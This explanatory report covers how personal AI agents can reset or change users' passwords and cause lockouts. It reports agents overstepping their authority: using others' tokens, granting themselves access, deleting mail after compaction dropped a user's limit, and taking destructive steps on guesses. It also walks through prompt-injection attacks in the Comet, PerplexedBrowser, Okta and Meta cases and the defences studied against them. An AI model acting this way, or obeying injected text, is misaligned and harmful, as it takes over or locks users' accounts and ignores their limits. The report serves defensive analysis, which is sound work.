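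Papirus's video commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* gives the fullest description of what happened. The model was not logged in to a service it needed. Instead of asking the user for credentials, it searched the system, found another person's access token and used it. On another occasion it took a token for the messaging service Slack and wrote to a bot from the user's account. All three accounts derive from Anthropic's disclosures, so they do not corroborate one another. But the company had no obvious reason to invent failures of its own model, and these took place during real work by its staff. The agent faced the same choice as in Joan's case and did not ask, but it took an existing credential rather than changing one.

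Anthropic reports that during Opus 4.6's training it saw no clear instances of deceptive or highly surprising actions that were not roughly aimed at solving the task. This supports the view that such actions serve the task. In *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vuppala describes similar behavior in tests of a workplace assistant meant to file requests for access to documents and dashboards. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had told it to. A user who says "I need this before six" could similarly prompt an agent to reset a password after a failed login.

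### An instruction lost in a summary

Even if a user tells the agent what it may not do, that instruction may no longer be in the context when the login fails. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software usually replaces the older parts of the context with a summary, a step developers call compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, that instruction no longer affects what the agent does.

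In February 2026, Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted mail without her approval. Her request had said "don't action until I tell you to", which Willison quotes from her post. She wrote that the size of her inbox triggered compaction, and that the agent lost this instruction in the process.

She was not sure this was the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but thought she might have missed one. Compaction also cannot explain why the agent ignored her later messages telling it to stop, because she sent them after the summary was made. The software may have held those messages until a series of commands finished, but her screenshot does not show whether it did.

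Experiments support her explanation. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models in 1,323 simulated sessions. In each session, the agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company or never to spend more than $100. After a long stretch of ordinary work, it received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Software checked the agent's final action, so the result did not depend on anyone's impression of its behavior.

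No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions on average. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. Chen then had AI judges check 81 of the summaries to see whether the rule had survived. Agents never broke it in the 18 sessions where it had, and broke it in 40% of the other 63. GLM-5.1 did well because of its own summaries. In a smaller test, Chen gave it summaries written by the DeepSeek model, and it broke the rules in 53% of sessions.

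The source of the rule also mattered. In a test with three models and five tasks, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which contains the developer's instructions and which the software keeps in full. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. A company's rule against opening reset links might therefore survive a long session in which Joan's "never change my passwords" is lost. Yue's agent apologised and told her it had saved her rule to memory. If Chen's result holds for OpenClaw, the rule could be lost again unless the software reloads it after each compaction.

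Models are more likely to follow norms that they learned in training. In Chen's sessions, compaction raised violations by 6 points for rules against acts that many models refuse anyway, such as revealing a social security number, and by 50 points for rules about otherwise harmless actions. Resetting a password is usually harmless and helpful, so a user's ban on it is probably one of the rules that agents lose more easily. However, Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and longer ones preserved more. When the software put the rule back into the context after every compaction, violations fell to zero.

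Other papers from 2026 report similar results. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents working under pressure overstepped in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits on their authority, and in none when it kept them. In the real user sessions with coding agents studied in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Asking for a better summary may not be enough. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to keep the safety rules, yet only 53% survived the first compaction and 10% the fifth. A personal agent that runs for weeks may go through many more compactions.

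### A wrong guess about the user or the page

An agent may keep to every limit it knows of and still reset a password because it has misread the situation. It may wrongly conclude from a failed login that the user has forgotten their password, or mistake an optional reminder to update an old password for a required step in placing an order. Both mistakes can happen without prompt injection, in which someone plants text to mislead the agent.

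Shayegani and colleagues built 90 desktop tasks to measure how often agents continue when they should stop. A third of the tasks leave out important information. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the file names, ran one without reading it and deleted all the files. In other tasks, they made up email addresses or transfer amounts.

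An AI judge recorded whether the agent set out to take the undesired action and whether it succeeded. The table shows some of the results for the tasks with missing information.

| Model | Set out to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 76.6% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 56.7% | 46.7% |
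| Average of all nine models | 74.0% | 42.6% |

Across all 90 tasks, agents set out to behave this way 80.8% of the time on average. The judge agreed with human reviewers in about 94% of the 48 runs they checked. But the researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often it happens in everyday use. The runs are more useful for showing how the failures happen. Agents often worked out how to do a task without considering whether to do it, and some justified a harmful step by pointing out that the user had asked for it. Telling agents to reflect first reduced the problem, but much of it remained.

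*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent for a restricted account on a computer that people can log in to remotely. The agent misread the request and turned on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack. The researchers found such failures by repeatedly rewording harmless requests until something went wrong. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, this worked for up to 72.5% of starting points in one group of tasks. That figure measures how easily a determined tester can find a bad wording, and an ordinary user will meet one far less often.

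### Do better models ask more often?

A more capable model should better understand what a reset does to Joan's other devices, so it might ask before making one. Some of the newest data on a closely related problem, destructive actions, support this. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a failure rate of 0.8% in a test of such actions, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5.

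The improvement was much smaller when testers used prefill, writing earlier steps in the model's name and letting it continue. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. An agent that has requested a password reset code is also partway through a course of action, so once the code is in its context, it might continue without asking the user, even if it would have asked at the login page.

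Later models have not clearly continued the trend. In September 2026, SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that Anthropic was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, after Claude models had broken into real systems during security evaluations. Agents in such evaluations are told to attack something, so we can't predict from these incidents how Mythos 5 would handle an ordinary task such as ordering coffee. But they are evidence against assuming that each new model will be more careful than the last.

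A bad decision can also do more damage when the agent is more capable. In the tasks with missing information, Llama-3.2-11B set out to do the undesired thing more often than Claude Opus 4, but carried it out about a third as often because it was less capable. Similarly, a strong agent is more likely than a weak one to find the code in Joan's mailbox and finish the reset.

None of these tests counted how often a model asks the user a question, so they cannot directly confirm that better models ask more. The closest evidence is a comparison by Qu and colleagues, in which the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped about 25 times as often in one agent as in another. Joan would learn more about her risk from how her agent's software handles a failed login than from which model it uses.

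## How a password change the user wanted can end in a lockout

An agent can also lock a user out while making a password change she asked for. Suppose a shop Joan uses announces that thieves have copied its customers' passwords, and she tells her agent, "Change my shop password and save the new one." If the agent changes the password on the shop's website but then fails to save the new one, Joan cannot log in.

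### Two copies of one password

A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a value calculated from the password that lets the site check a login but not work out the password itself. The user keeps the actual password, usually in a password store on her phone or in her browser. She can log in as long as her password matches the site's hash.

A password change has to update both the website and the password store. These usually belong to different companies, and no single operation updates both. If the connection drops or the agent runs out of steps between the two updates, one has the new password and the other still has the old one.

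| The website accepts | Joan's store holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old password | Old password | Nothing has changed, and she can log in |
| New password | New password | The change is complete, and she can log in |
| New password | Old password | Lockout, unless a copy of the new password exists elsewhere |
| Old password | New password | Lockout, unless she remembers the old password or has another copy |

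The lockout in the third row is usually the worse of the two, because the new password is a long random string that Joan has never seen and the shop's staff cannot recover it from the hash. This can also happen without an agent. *Agentic Password Updates* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a comment by Rob Mathers, who still sees Apple's Safari browser fail to save some of the passwords it generates.

In the fourth row, the old password still works, so Joan only needs to find it. *Apple's Passwords App Gains Version History Feature* (2025) reports that the app gained a history of changed logins in 2025, where a user can look up the earlier password. The history doesn't help in the third row, because the new password was never saved to the store.

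Joan can normally end either lockout with a reset link, unless the agent was changing her mailbox password. A reader of Tsai's blog considered Apple's automatic updates not very dangerous, with the same exception.

### More copies, and forms that mislead

Many users have more than one password store. As in the coffee order, the agent may save the new password only in its own store, and then the agent can log in but Joan can't.

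Sharing an account with family puts copies of the password on more devices. Joan shares a film-streaming account with her mother, who typed the password into her television. Even if the password is changed correctly, her mother can't log in afterwards, though Joan can. Apple's *Use the Passwords app to create, manage, and share passwords and passkeys* describes a password store that can share logins, which would solve the problem on her mother's iPhone but not on a television that keeps its own copy.

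Outdated copies of the password do more harm when the provider ends the account's other sessions after a password change. An older mail program on Joan's laptop may then try to log in with the old password every few minutes. The provider may mistake this for someone guessing passwords and block the account, even though Joan and her agent both have the right one.

The website's password rules can also cause a lockout. Suppose the agent generates a 20-character password, but the form allows only 16 characters and drops the last four without a message. The saved password still works if the login page drops them too. Otherwise, both the saved password and the old one fail. The first 16 characters would work, but few users would think of trying them.

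A site can also show the wrong result. It may confirm a password change that does not take effect until the user clicks a link in an email. An agent that trusts the confirmation will replace a working password in the store with one that doesn't work. The reverse happens when the site accepts the new password but the connection fails before the confirmation page loads. The agent sees an error, assumes nothing has changed and discards the only copy of the new password.

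Website developers would prevent some of these mistakes by following Google's *Optimizations for Automated Password Change*. It recommends that sites put their password rules in the form's code, where software can read them, and show a confirmation or error message close to the form.

### A safe order of operations

In *Implementing the change-password-url spec*, a user on the forum of the password manager Bitwarden asked whether people should change a password in the app before they open the website's change page. Neither order is safe if the store can hold only one password per account. Changing the password on the website first risks the failure in the third row of the table, and changing it in the store first risks the failure in the fourth.

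Keeping both passwords until the new one has passed a test avoids this. The order below is a proposal that follows from the four combinations and does not describe any product.

1. *Check the old password.* The agent logs in with the copy from Joan's store. This confirms that the copy is right and that the agent has opened the right account.

2. *Save the candidate.* The agent generates a password that fits the site's rules and saves it beside the old one, marked as a candidate.

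3. *Submit the change.* The agent enters the old password and the candidate on the site's change page and sends the form.

4. *Test the new login.* The agent opens a separate browser session without the site's cookies and logs in with the candidate from the store. In the original window, the open session might let it in whatever the password was. Taking the password from the store also shows that the saved copy is correct.

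5. *Mark the change complete.* The candidate becomes the current password, and the old one stays in the history for a while.

| The agent stops after | The website accepts | The store holds | Can Joan log in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the old password | Old | Old | Yes |
| Saving the candidate | Old | Both | Yes, with the old one |
| Submitting the change | Old or new | Both | Yes, with one of the two, unless the site altered the new one |
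| Testing the new login | New | Both | Yes, with the new one |
| Marking the change complete | New | New, with the old one in the history | Yes |

An interruption before the agent submits the form is harmless. If the interruption comes during or just after submission, the agent won't know which password the site accepts, but it can find out by trying the new password once and, if that fails, the old one once. If the new password works, the agent finishes the remaining steps. If the old one works, the site may still be waiting for the change to be confirmed by email, so the agent should check for a confirmation email before discarding the new password.

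If neither works, the site has probably shortened or altered the new password. The agent should then stop, because more attempts may lead the provider to block the account. It should leave the original session open and tell Joan, who can decide whether to reset the password. Some providers delay sensitive changes or let users reverse them, which gives her another way to recover the account.

The test may require a one-time code. If the code goes to Joan's phone, the agent has to wait for her, and both passwords should stay in the store until she answers.

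A credential broker could keep track of all this instead of the AI model. It could save the candidate password and fill in the test login without showing the model either password, and it would still have both if compaction removed the earlier steps from the model's context.

When a user asks for many password changes at once, the agent should test each account before it starts the next. Suppose one change in 100 ends in a lockout. If the failures are independent, someone who updates 18 accounts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%, of losing access to at least one. A fault in the password store could affect all 18, but testing after each change would catch it at the first account. The agent should change the mailbox password last, since the user may need the mailbox to repair the other accounts.

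### Apple's automatic updates

Apple (2026) announced on 8 June that its Passwords app, which already warned users about weak and compromised passwords, would replace them "with just a tap". AI models and Safari would go to each website, sign in and change the password. This happens in the background, according to MacRumors' *Apple Passwords Can Now Automatically Fix Weak and Compromised Passwords* (2026). Apple limited the feature to "eligible accounts" and said that its AI features run partly on the device and partly on servers that do not store users' personal data.

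Apple's announcement does not give the order in which the app updates the website and its own saved password. iCulture's *Apple stelt handige Wachtwoorden-functie van iOS 27 uit* describes a change on the website followed by a save in the app. If the new password isn't stored anywhere else, an interruption between these steps would lock the user out. But the article is short, and the app may well keep a temporary copy that the article doesn't mention.

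Tsai quotes two reviewers who published results from their own accounts. Dan Moren tried the first public beta of iOS 27 in July. The app listed compromised passwords as ones it could update, and it succeeded with 5 of 18. Jason Snell, reviewing macOS 27 in September, reported a success rate of about 8%.

These were informal trials, and the two men had different accounts and possibly different versions of the software. Moren's result is 28%, but with 18 accounts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 53%. Snell's figure is consistent with one success in 12 attempts. Together, the trials are good evidence that the beta was unreliable, but they give only a rough idea of how unreliable. iCulture also tried the feature and found that it failed too often.

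None of this shows that the feature locked anyone out, and neither reviewer mentions losing access to an account in the passages that Tsai quotes. An update can fail without locking the user out. For example, if the app can't find the change page, or stops when the site asks for a code, the old password still works and is still in the store. A tool that succeeds with 95% of accounts could still cause several lockouts if it fails on the others after the site has accepted the new password, whereas a tool that succeeds with only 8% causes none if it leaves the rest untouched. To measure the risk, a tester would have to try the saved password after each failed update, and neither reviewer reports doing so.

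Apple withdrew the feature before release. Miller (2026), in *Apple says two iOS 27 features aren’t coming until a ‘future software update’*, writes that Reddit users had noticed it was missing from the fifth beta of iOS 27. In the week before the release on 14 September, Apple changed its website to promise the feature in a later update. The delay also applied to iPads and Macs. Snell confirms that the feature was missing from the first version of macOS 27 and expects it to return later in the year. According to iCulture, Apple gave no public reason for the delay, but the low success rates are a likely explanation.

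By 1 December 2026 there was no sign that Apple had restored automatic password changes. Gulf News' *iOS 27.2 is here* reports that the other delayed feature, suggestions in Messages, returned in iOS 27.2. Neither that article nor Business Today's *Apple rolls out iOS 27.2 update* lists automatic password changes. Appleosophy's *Here’s everything that’s new in iOS 27.3 beta 1* (2026) doesn't list them either, nor does TuttoTech's summary of the first three iOS 27.3 betas, *Affinamenti in vista del rilascio* (2026). These outlets could have overlooked a small change, and TuttoTech thought later betas might still bring some of the features Apple had announced.

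### Google's automatic changes in Chrome

Google offers a narrower service in its Chrome browser. When a user signs in to a supported site with a password that has appeared in a public data breach, Chrome may offer to change it. If she accepts, Chrome opens the site's change form in the background, fills in a strong new password and submits it.

This is a good moment to ask because the user has just logged in, so the old password evidently works, and she is at her computer if the site requires a code. Apple's app, by contrast, works through a list of saved passwords, some of which may be years out of date.

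Google also limits the feature to adults in the United States who use Chrome with sync turned on, and to a small number of English-language websites, according to *Automated password change*. The limit on websites probably prevents many failures, since Google can leave out sites whose forms cause trouble, but neither of Google's pages gives a success rate or lockout rate.

According to Google's page for developers, Chrome saves the new password "after the process is done". Read literally, this means the website accepts the new password before Chrome saves it, which is riskier than saving it first. Google does not say whether Chrome keeps a temporary copy until then. The user can cancel during the change, but this does not restore the old password if the site has already accepted the new one. A cancel button should therefore either disappear once Chrome submits the form or trigger a test of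 both passwords.

An earlier version of the feature used Duplex on the Web, a Google technology for completing tasks on websites. In *Fix your passwords in Chrome with a single tap*, Google said that users could take over at any point and finish the change by hand. This helps when the software gets stuck on an unfamiliar form, but a user who takes over after the form has been submitted also needs to know which new password the software entered.

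Google now appears to be testing a broader approach. Android Authority found a hidden setting in an experimental desktop version of Chrome that adds a "Change it for me" button and has Gemini, Google's AI model, change the password. If Gemini can attempt this on sites outside the supported list, the feature will help with more accounts, but it will also encounter more of the unfamiliar forms that probably caused the failures in Apple's beta.

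### A standard address for the change page

Software has to find the right page before it can change a password. O'Connor (2020), an Apple engineer, wrote that nearly all password managers could only open a website and leave the user to find the page. She and her colleague Ricky Mondello proposed that every site use the same address for its password-change page.

Their proposal is now a draft standard, *A Well-Known URL for Changing Passwords* (2024), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. A password manager adds `/.well-known/change-password` to the site's domain and requests that address over a secure connection. The site replies with a temporary redirect to its password-change page, which must be at a different address. If the site later moves the page, it only has to update the redirect.

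The address is for changing passwords, not resetting them, a distinction specification.website also makes. An agent that starts there is therefore less likely to begin a reset by mistake, and it does not have to fetch a link from the user's mailbox.

But the standard only helps software find the page for changing a password. As Tsai points out, it is not an API for changing passwords. It gives software no way to submit a new password, learn the site's rules or get a reliable answer about whether the change succeeded. Finding the page can also go wrong, because some websites report success for addresses that don't exist. The W3C draft still lists a test for such sites as an open issue.

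Adoption is also incomplete. Chrome and the password manager 1Password already supported the address in 2026, but adding it to WordPress was still under discussion, years after developers had asked for it. On a site without the address, an agent has to search the menus, as a person would.

Apple has long let developers add an extension to their apps that lets a user replace a weak password with a strong one by tapping a button, as its security documentation describes. The app's developer supplies the code for the change, so no AI model has to interpret a form. The method works only in apps whose developers have added it, and the new password still has to reach both the provider and the user's password store.

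## Resets brought about by a third party

In the coffee order, the agent started the reset itself to finish Joan's task. An outsider can also cause a reset or another unauthorised change, either by writing text that the agent reads and obeys or by taking over the messaging account through which the user instructs it. Researchers have demonstrated both methods on test accounts. In 2026, attackers used a company's support assistant to reset the passwords of thousands of real accounts.

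### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text placed in a page or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include direct attacks, where the user types the instructions, as well as indirect ones, where an adversary puts them in a web page, email or document that the model processes during a task. Indirect attacks matter more for personal agents, since users have little reason to attack their own accounts.

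The attack works because the agent's software puts the user's request and the stranger's text into the same context, and the model has to tell them apart by their wording and position. Developers can mark where outside text begins and train models not to obey it, but this is a learned habit that sometimes fails. The agent also cannot ignore everything in a message. If a courier writes that Joan must choose a new delivery date, she probably wants the agent to act on it.

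When the model mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction, it acts with the user's authority. The shop or bank receives a request from the user's own session, with no sign that someone else wrote the instruction.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one in 78,000. An ordinary page is therefore unlikely to contain one, but an attacker who wants to reach a particular person can send that person one by email.

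### Why a mailbox and a browser are a risky combination

An agent with access to both Joan's mailbox and a browser can request a password reset and complete it without her. Strangers can also reach the agent through the mailbox, since anyone who knows her email address can send her a message.

The attacker can get into Joan's account without her password or phone, and without changing the password, if her agent gives away a login code. This can happen when Joan asks the agent for something ordinary, such as a summary of today's mail, and it follows the attacker's instructions in the text it reads.

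### The Comet demonstrations

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information*, reports that Comet followed hidden instructions on a web page and leaked a user's one-time code. The monitor classes this as an incident with direct harm. The entry's text is AI-generated and does not identify the user or the researchers.

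The details match a demonstration in *Agentic Browser Security*, which Chaikin and Kaul Sahib published in August 2025. Both work for Brave, a rival browser company. It seems very likely that the entry is based on this demonstration, in which case the "user" was a tester and nobody was harmed.

In the demonstration, a user who was logged in to Gmail asked Comet to summarise a Reddit post. A comment on the post contained instructions for the agent. Comet requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read it in Gmail and disclosed it where an attacker could see it. The user did nothing after asking for the summary. No password changed, but an agent that can request and read a login code can probably do the same with a reset code.

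Brave has a commercial interest in showing a rival's faults, but Perplexity acknowledged this one and issued a first fix within two days of the report on 25 July 2025. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found that fix incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had solved the problem, but after publication they found that the fix was still incomplete. Kaul Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that further discoveries showed that the whole industry was at risk.

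A second demonstration did change a password. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, a user asks Comet to handle a calendar invitation that contains an attacker's text. Comet opens the user's account in 1Password, a password manager, changes the account's password to one the attacker knows, and sends the attacker the account's Secret Key, which 1Password requires to log in on a new device. Comet made this unauthorised change through the account's settings, so it was not a reset.

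The change required the current password, but 1Password's browser extension filled it in. In the setup that Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. Asking for the current password gives little protection when the agent's browser can fill it in.

A second factor would have kept the attacker from logging in, according to Zenity Labs, but it would not have stopped Comet from disclosing passwords stored in the vault. It might not have prevented a lockout either, since Comet could still have changed the owner's password to one she did not know.

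The researchers reported the attack to both companies in November 2025. 1Password added settings that turn off automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before it fills in a password. Together these settings would have stopped the attack, but users have to switch them on. Perplexity improved its detection of injected text and made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation.

### An agent controlled through a stolen messaging account

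An attacker who takes over the account a user uses to message an agent can give the agent instructions directly, without hiding them in a page. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested this for the identity-security company Okta with agents running on OpenClaw. In their main scenario, a user had given an agent full access to a computer, including Apple's password store, and controlled the agent through the messaging service Telegram. They assumed that an attacker had already taken over the user's Telegram account.

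The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at first agreed to keep an access token out of the chat for security reasons. After a restart, it no longer had that conversation in its context, and the testers obtained the token through Telegram. The agent stopped being cautious once it lost the text that had prompted its caution, as also happened with the instructions lost in compaction.

Results varied in the other tests. One agent disclosed a token for a test Gmail account, but immediately warned that this was unsafe and told the user to revoke it. Another ran on a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions. When the testers asked it to fill in an inquiry form for a fictional pie shop, it put all its stored credentials into the email field, although nobody had asked for them. Agents running on Claude models often noticed suspicious requests and refused them.

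Kirk and Daly show that these failures can happen, but they do not report how often each test succeeded. Okta also sells tools for controlling agents. None of the agents in the report changed a password, though a token that grants read access to a mailbox can expose reset links.

These tests did not include Muse or Instinct, but users can message both through WhatsApp. Someone who takes over a user's WhatsApp account might be able to instruct the agent as that user, unless the product has a further check. Training the agent to ignore text from strangers would not help, because these instructions would come from the user's own account.

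### Meta's support assistant

*Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Meta announced an AI assistant in March 2026 to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. By the end of May, attackers were using it to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to someone else's account. The assistant sent a code to that address, which allowed the attacker to reset the password. Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member.

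Meta and outside experts explain the failure differently. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the AI tool worked as intended. It blames a bug in separate code that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account, so the system sent reset links to addresses it should have rejected. Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos called the attack a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, which cites The Guardian. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) uses an older term, "confused deputy", for a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

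Unlike outsiders, Meta could inspect the code, but it also had reason to protect the reputation of its AI product. According to all the explanations, the system did not compare the new address with those already on the account. If it had, it would not have sent the link, whatever the attacker told the assistant.

#### How many accounts attackers entered

Meta reported to the state of Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people in total. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The newsletter *this week in security* describes the figure as "at least 20,225", but Meta's explanation suggests the true number may be lower. Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no second factor and had probably been entered by an outsider. Some of those logins may have come from the real owners, so Meta calls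 its count for Nebraska an upper bound, and SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the total.

The figure is an upper bound on break-ins, but the number of password resets could be higher because the figure leaves out accounts where an attacker reset the password and a second factor then blocked the login. The owners of those accounts would still have found that their old passwords no longer worked. Meta has not published a number for these cases.

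The dates are also somewhat uncertain. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) tells users that the misuse lasted from 17 April to 31 May, about six weeks. Tangermann cites a report by the news site 404 Media, based on Telegram messages, that the flaw had existed for several months.

#### Whether a second factor protected the accounts

According to Meta, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not set up a second factor. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers behind the video also said their method failed on accounts with a second factor. They had no obvious reason to understate what they could do, which makes Meta's statement more credible.

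Other reports seem to conflict with Meta's statement. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* reports that attackers could request resets even for accounts with two-factor authentication. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta, because requesting a reset is not the same as logging in. Tangermann goes further, writing that the changed email address let attackers complete two-factor authentication. Malwarebytes reports that attackers got past enhanced security, apparently with fake videos of the owners, but this sounds like a face check rather than a second factor.

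Most likely, a second factor generally kept attackers out but did not always stop them from resetting the password. Journalists writing around the time of the discovery had to rely largely on the attackers' videos and messages. Meta's later letter is more precise than those early reports, but no independent investigator has confirmed it.

### What carries over to personal agents

Meta's assistant took requests from anyone and could start a reset for other people's accounts, so one missing check exposed many users at once. Joan's agent works only for her and can change only the accounts it has access to. The Instagram figures are therefore no evidence of how often personal agents reset passwords.

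A second factor may also protect Joan less well than it protected Instagram users. The attackers could not read the codes on the owners' phones, but Joan's agent can read hers because she lets it read her laptop screen, where her text messages appear.

Both systems do use an AI model to handle requests for credential changes, and the model cannot tell from the words alone who wrote them. An impostor can send Meta's assistant the same sentence the account's owner would. Human support staff have this problem too, and Ian Goldin of Lumen's security research group, Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can trick chatbots much as they trick employees.

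A better model might detect more impostors, but it could still be wrong. If it approved one false request in 1,000, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be fully independent, and a provider could limit their number. Ordinary software that compares two email addresses gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the request, so a model's judgement that a request is genuine cannot replace such a check.

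Ordinary software can also fail, and Meta says it did. But a developer can test the check before release by requesting a reset with an unknown address, and a single fix then protects every account.

An identity check is not enough for a personal agent. In the Comet demonstrations, the agent used the user's own session to do things the user had not asked for. In Okta's main scenario, someone else sent messages from the user's account. The system also needs evidence that the user wants this particular change, in a form that neither the agent nor a thief who controls the messaging account can fake. A confirmation gate that meets this condition can provide it.

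### Separating instructions from data

Some researchers try to contain prompt injection by splitting the agent into two models. One plans the task and receives only trusted text, such as the user's request. The other reads web pages and messages but cannot act. Ordinary software carries out the plan and passes information between the two models.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design for agents that work through a screen. Before the agent looks at anything, a planner writes the whole plan, including branches for events such as a cookie notice. If Joan asks the agent to order coffee and the plan contains no password change, text on the shop's page cannot add one.

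This protective design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, the simulated desktop. An agent that would normally finish 70 tasks in 100 would finish about 40 at best.

The design stops a stranger from adding a step, but false information can still steer the agent into a branch that the planner has already written. If Joan's plan includes "if the login fails, reset the password", a misleading page might trigger the reset. Foerster and colleagues did not test this example, but it follows from the weakness they describe. A planner should therefore leave out such a branch unless the user has agreed to it.

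Seip and colleagues recover much of the lost performance by letting the planner see part of the screen. Their software hides everything that someone other than the site's operator could have written and shows the rest, such as menus and buttons. If the planner needs a hidden value, such as a name from a forum post, a component without access to that value uses trusted sources to determine what it should look like. Ordinary software then checks whether the value matches. They rejected asking another model to approve the value, because an attacker could write text that persuades the model to approve it.

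On one of the tests, the agent completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the earlier design, and no attack succeeded. This comparison does not measure how much the protection reduces task completion relative to an unprotected agent. The method also assumes that the user has listed trusted sites and email contacts and that no attacker controls them, so it would not protect against a stolen messaging account.

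Instructions and data have to stay separate when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an agent can include a stranger's text in its own request, and the next agent then treats that text as a trusted instruction. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and 0.0% when instructions and data also travelled separately between agents. The full protection reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly with the strongest models.

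Less strict defences interfere less with ordinary tasks but let some attacks through. *ATrust* (2026), which adjusts what an agent trusts as it works, reduced successful attacks from 50.19% to 3.61% while lowering performance on ordinary tasks by only 1.67%. Those results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Real attackers can also change their text when a defence blocks it. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences on the same model stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence got past four of them. Progent was the exception. Defences built into the system around the model generally held up best.

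## Limiting which accounts, messages and passwords an agent can reach

Limiting an agent's access helps against both prompt injection and an agent that resets a password without being asked in order to finish a task, because the agent cannot open a reset link it cannot reach. Other defences against prompt injection either let some attacks through or make the agent less useful, and they do little to stop resets the agent starts itself. Mailbox access is the most important to limit. Permission to read mail sounds harmless, but it can let an agent use reset emails to get into other accounts.

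### Why read-only mail access can change other accounts

The argument has four premises.

1. *Reset messages arrive by mail.* Joan's carrier, shop and social network all send reset links to her mailbox. Holloway's *How to Protect Your Passwords and Email* warns that people who lose their email are one reset message away from losing their other accounts.

2. *Anyone can request a reset.* Many sites ask only for a username or an email address, and the older messages in the mailbox show which sites Joan uses.

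3. *Whoever can read the message and use a browser can set a new password.* The site checks the value in the link, not who opened it. Nobody has to send, delete or answer any mail.

4. *A personal agent usually has a browser.* Muse and Instinct both do.

Read-only access to a mailbox can be enough to change passwords on other accounts. Holloway warns about intruders who take over the whole mailbox, but the same argument applies to anyone who can read it.

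A second factor can make the third premise false, depending on when the site asks for it. Joan's bank wants a texted code before it accepts a new password, so the mailed link is not enough. Other sites ask for the second factor only at login. On those sites, the agent can still change the password, so Joan's old one stops working even though the agent can't log in. This may have happened to some Instagram users when attackers reset their passwords through Meta's support assistant.

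The code also has to go somewhere the agent can't read. An emailed code adds no protection if the agent reads Joan's email, and a texted code adds little if it can see her text messages. Many providers issue recovery codes, which let a user in when she has lost her second factor. Huntress' *Plain Text Passwords* points out that anyone who finds these codes in an unprotected file can skip the second factor. If Joan emailed herself the codes, an agent with access to her mailbox could find them too.

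The fourth premise fails for an assistant that can only search mail and answer Joan's questions, because it can read the link but can't open it. An assistant without a browser is safe from this problem only if it also can't send a message, post a comment or load an address that someone else chose. Otherwise, it could pass the link to an attacker, who could open it himself. In Brave's Comet demonstration, the agent disclosed a login code where an attacker could see it.

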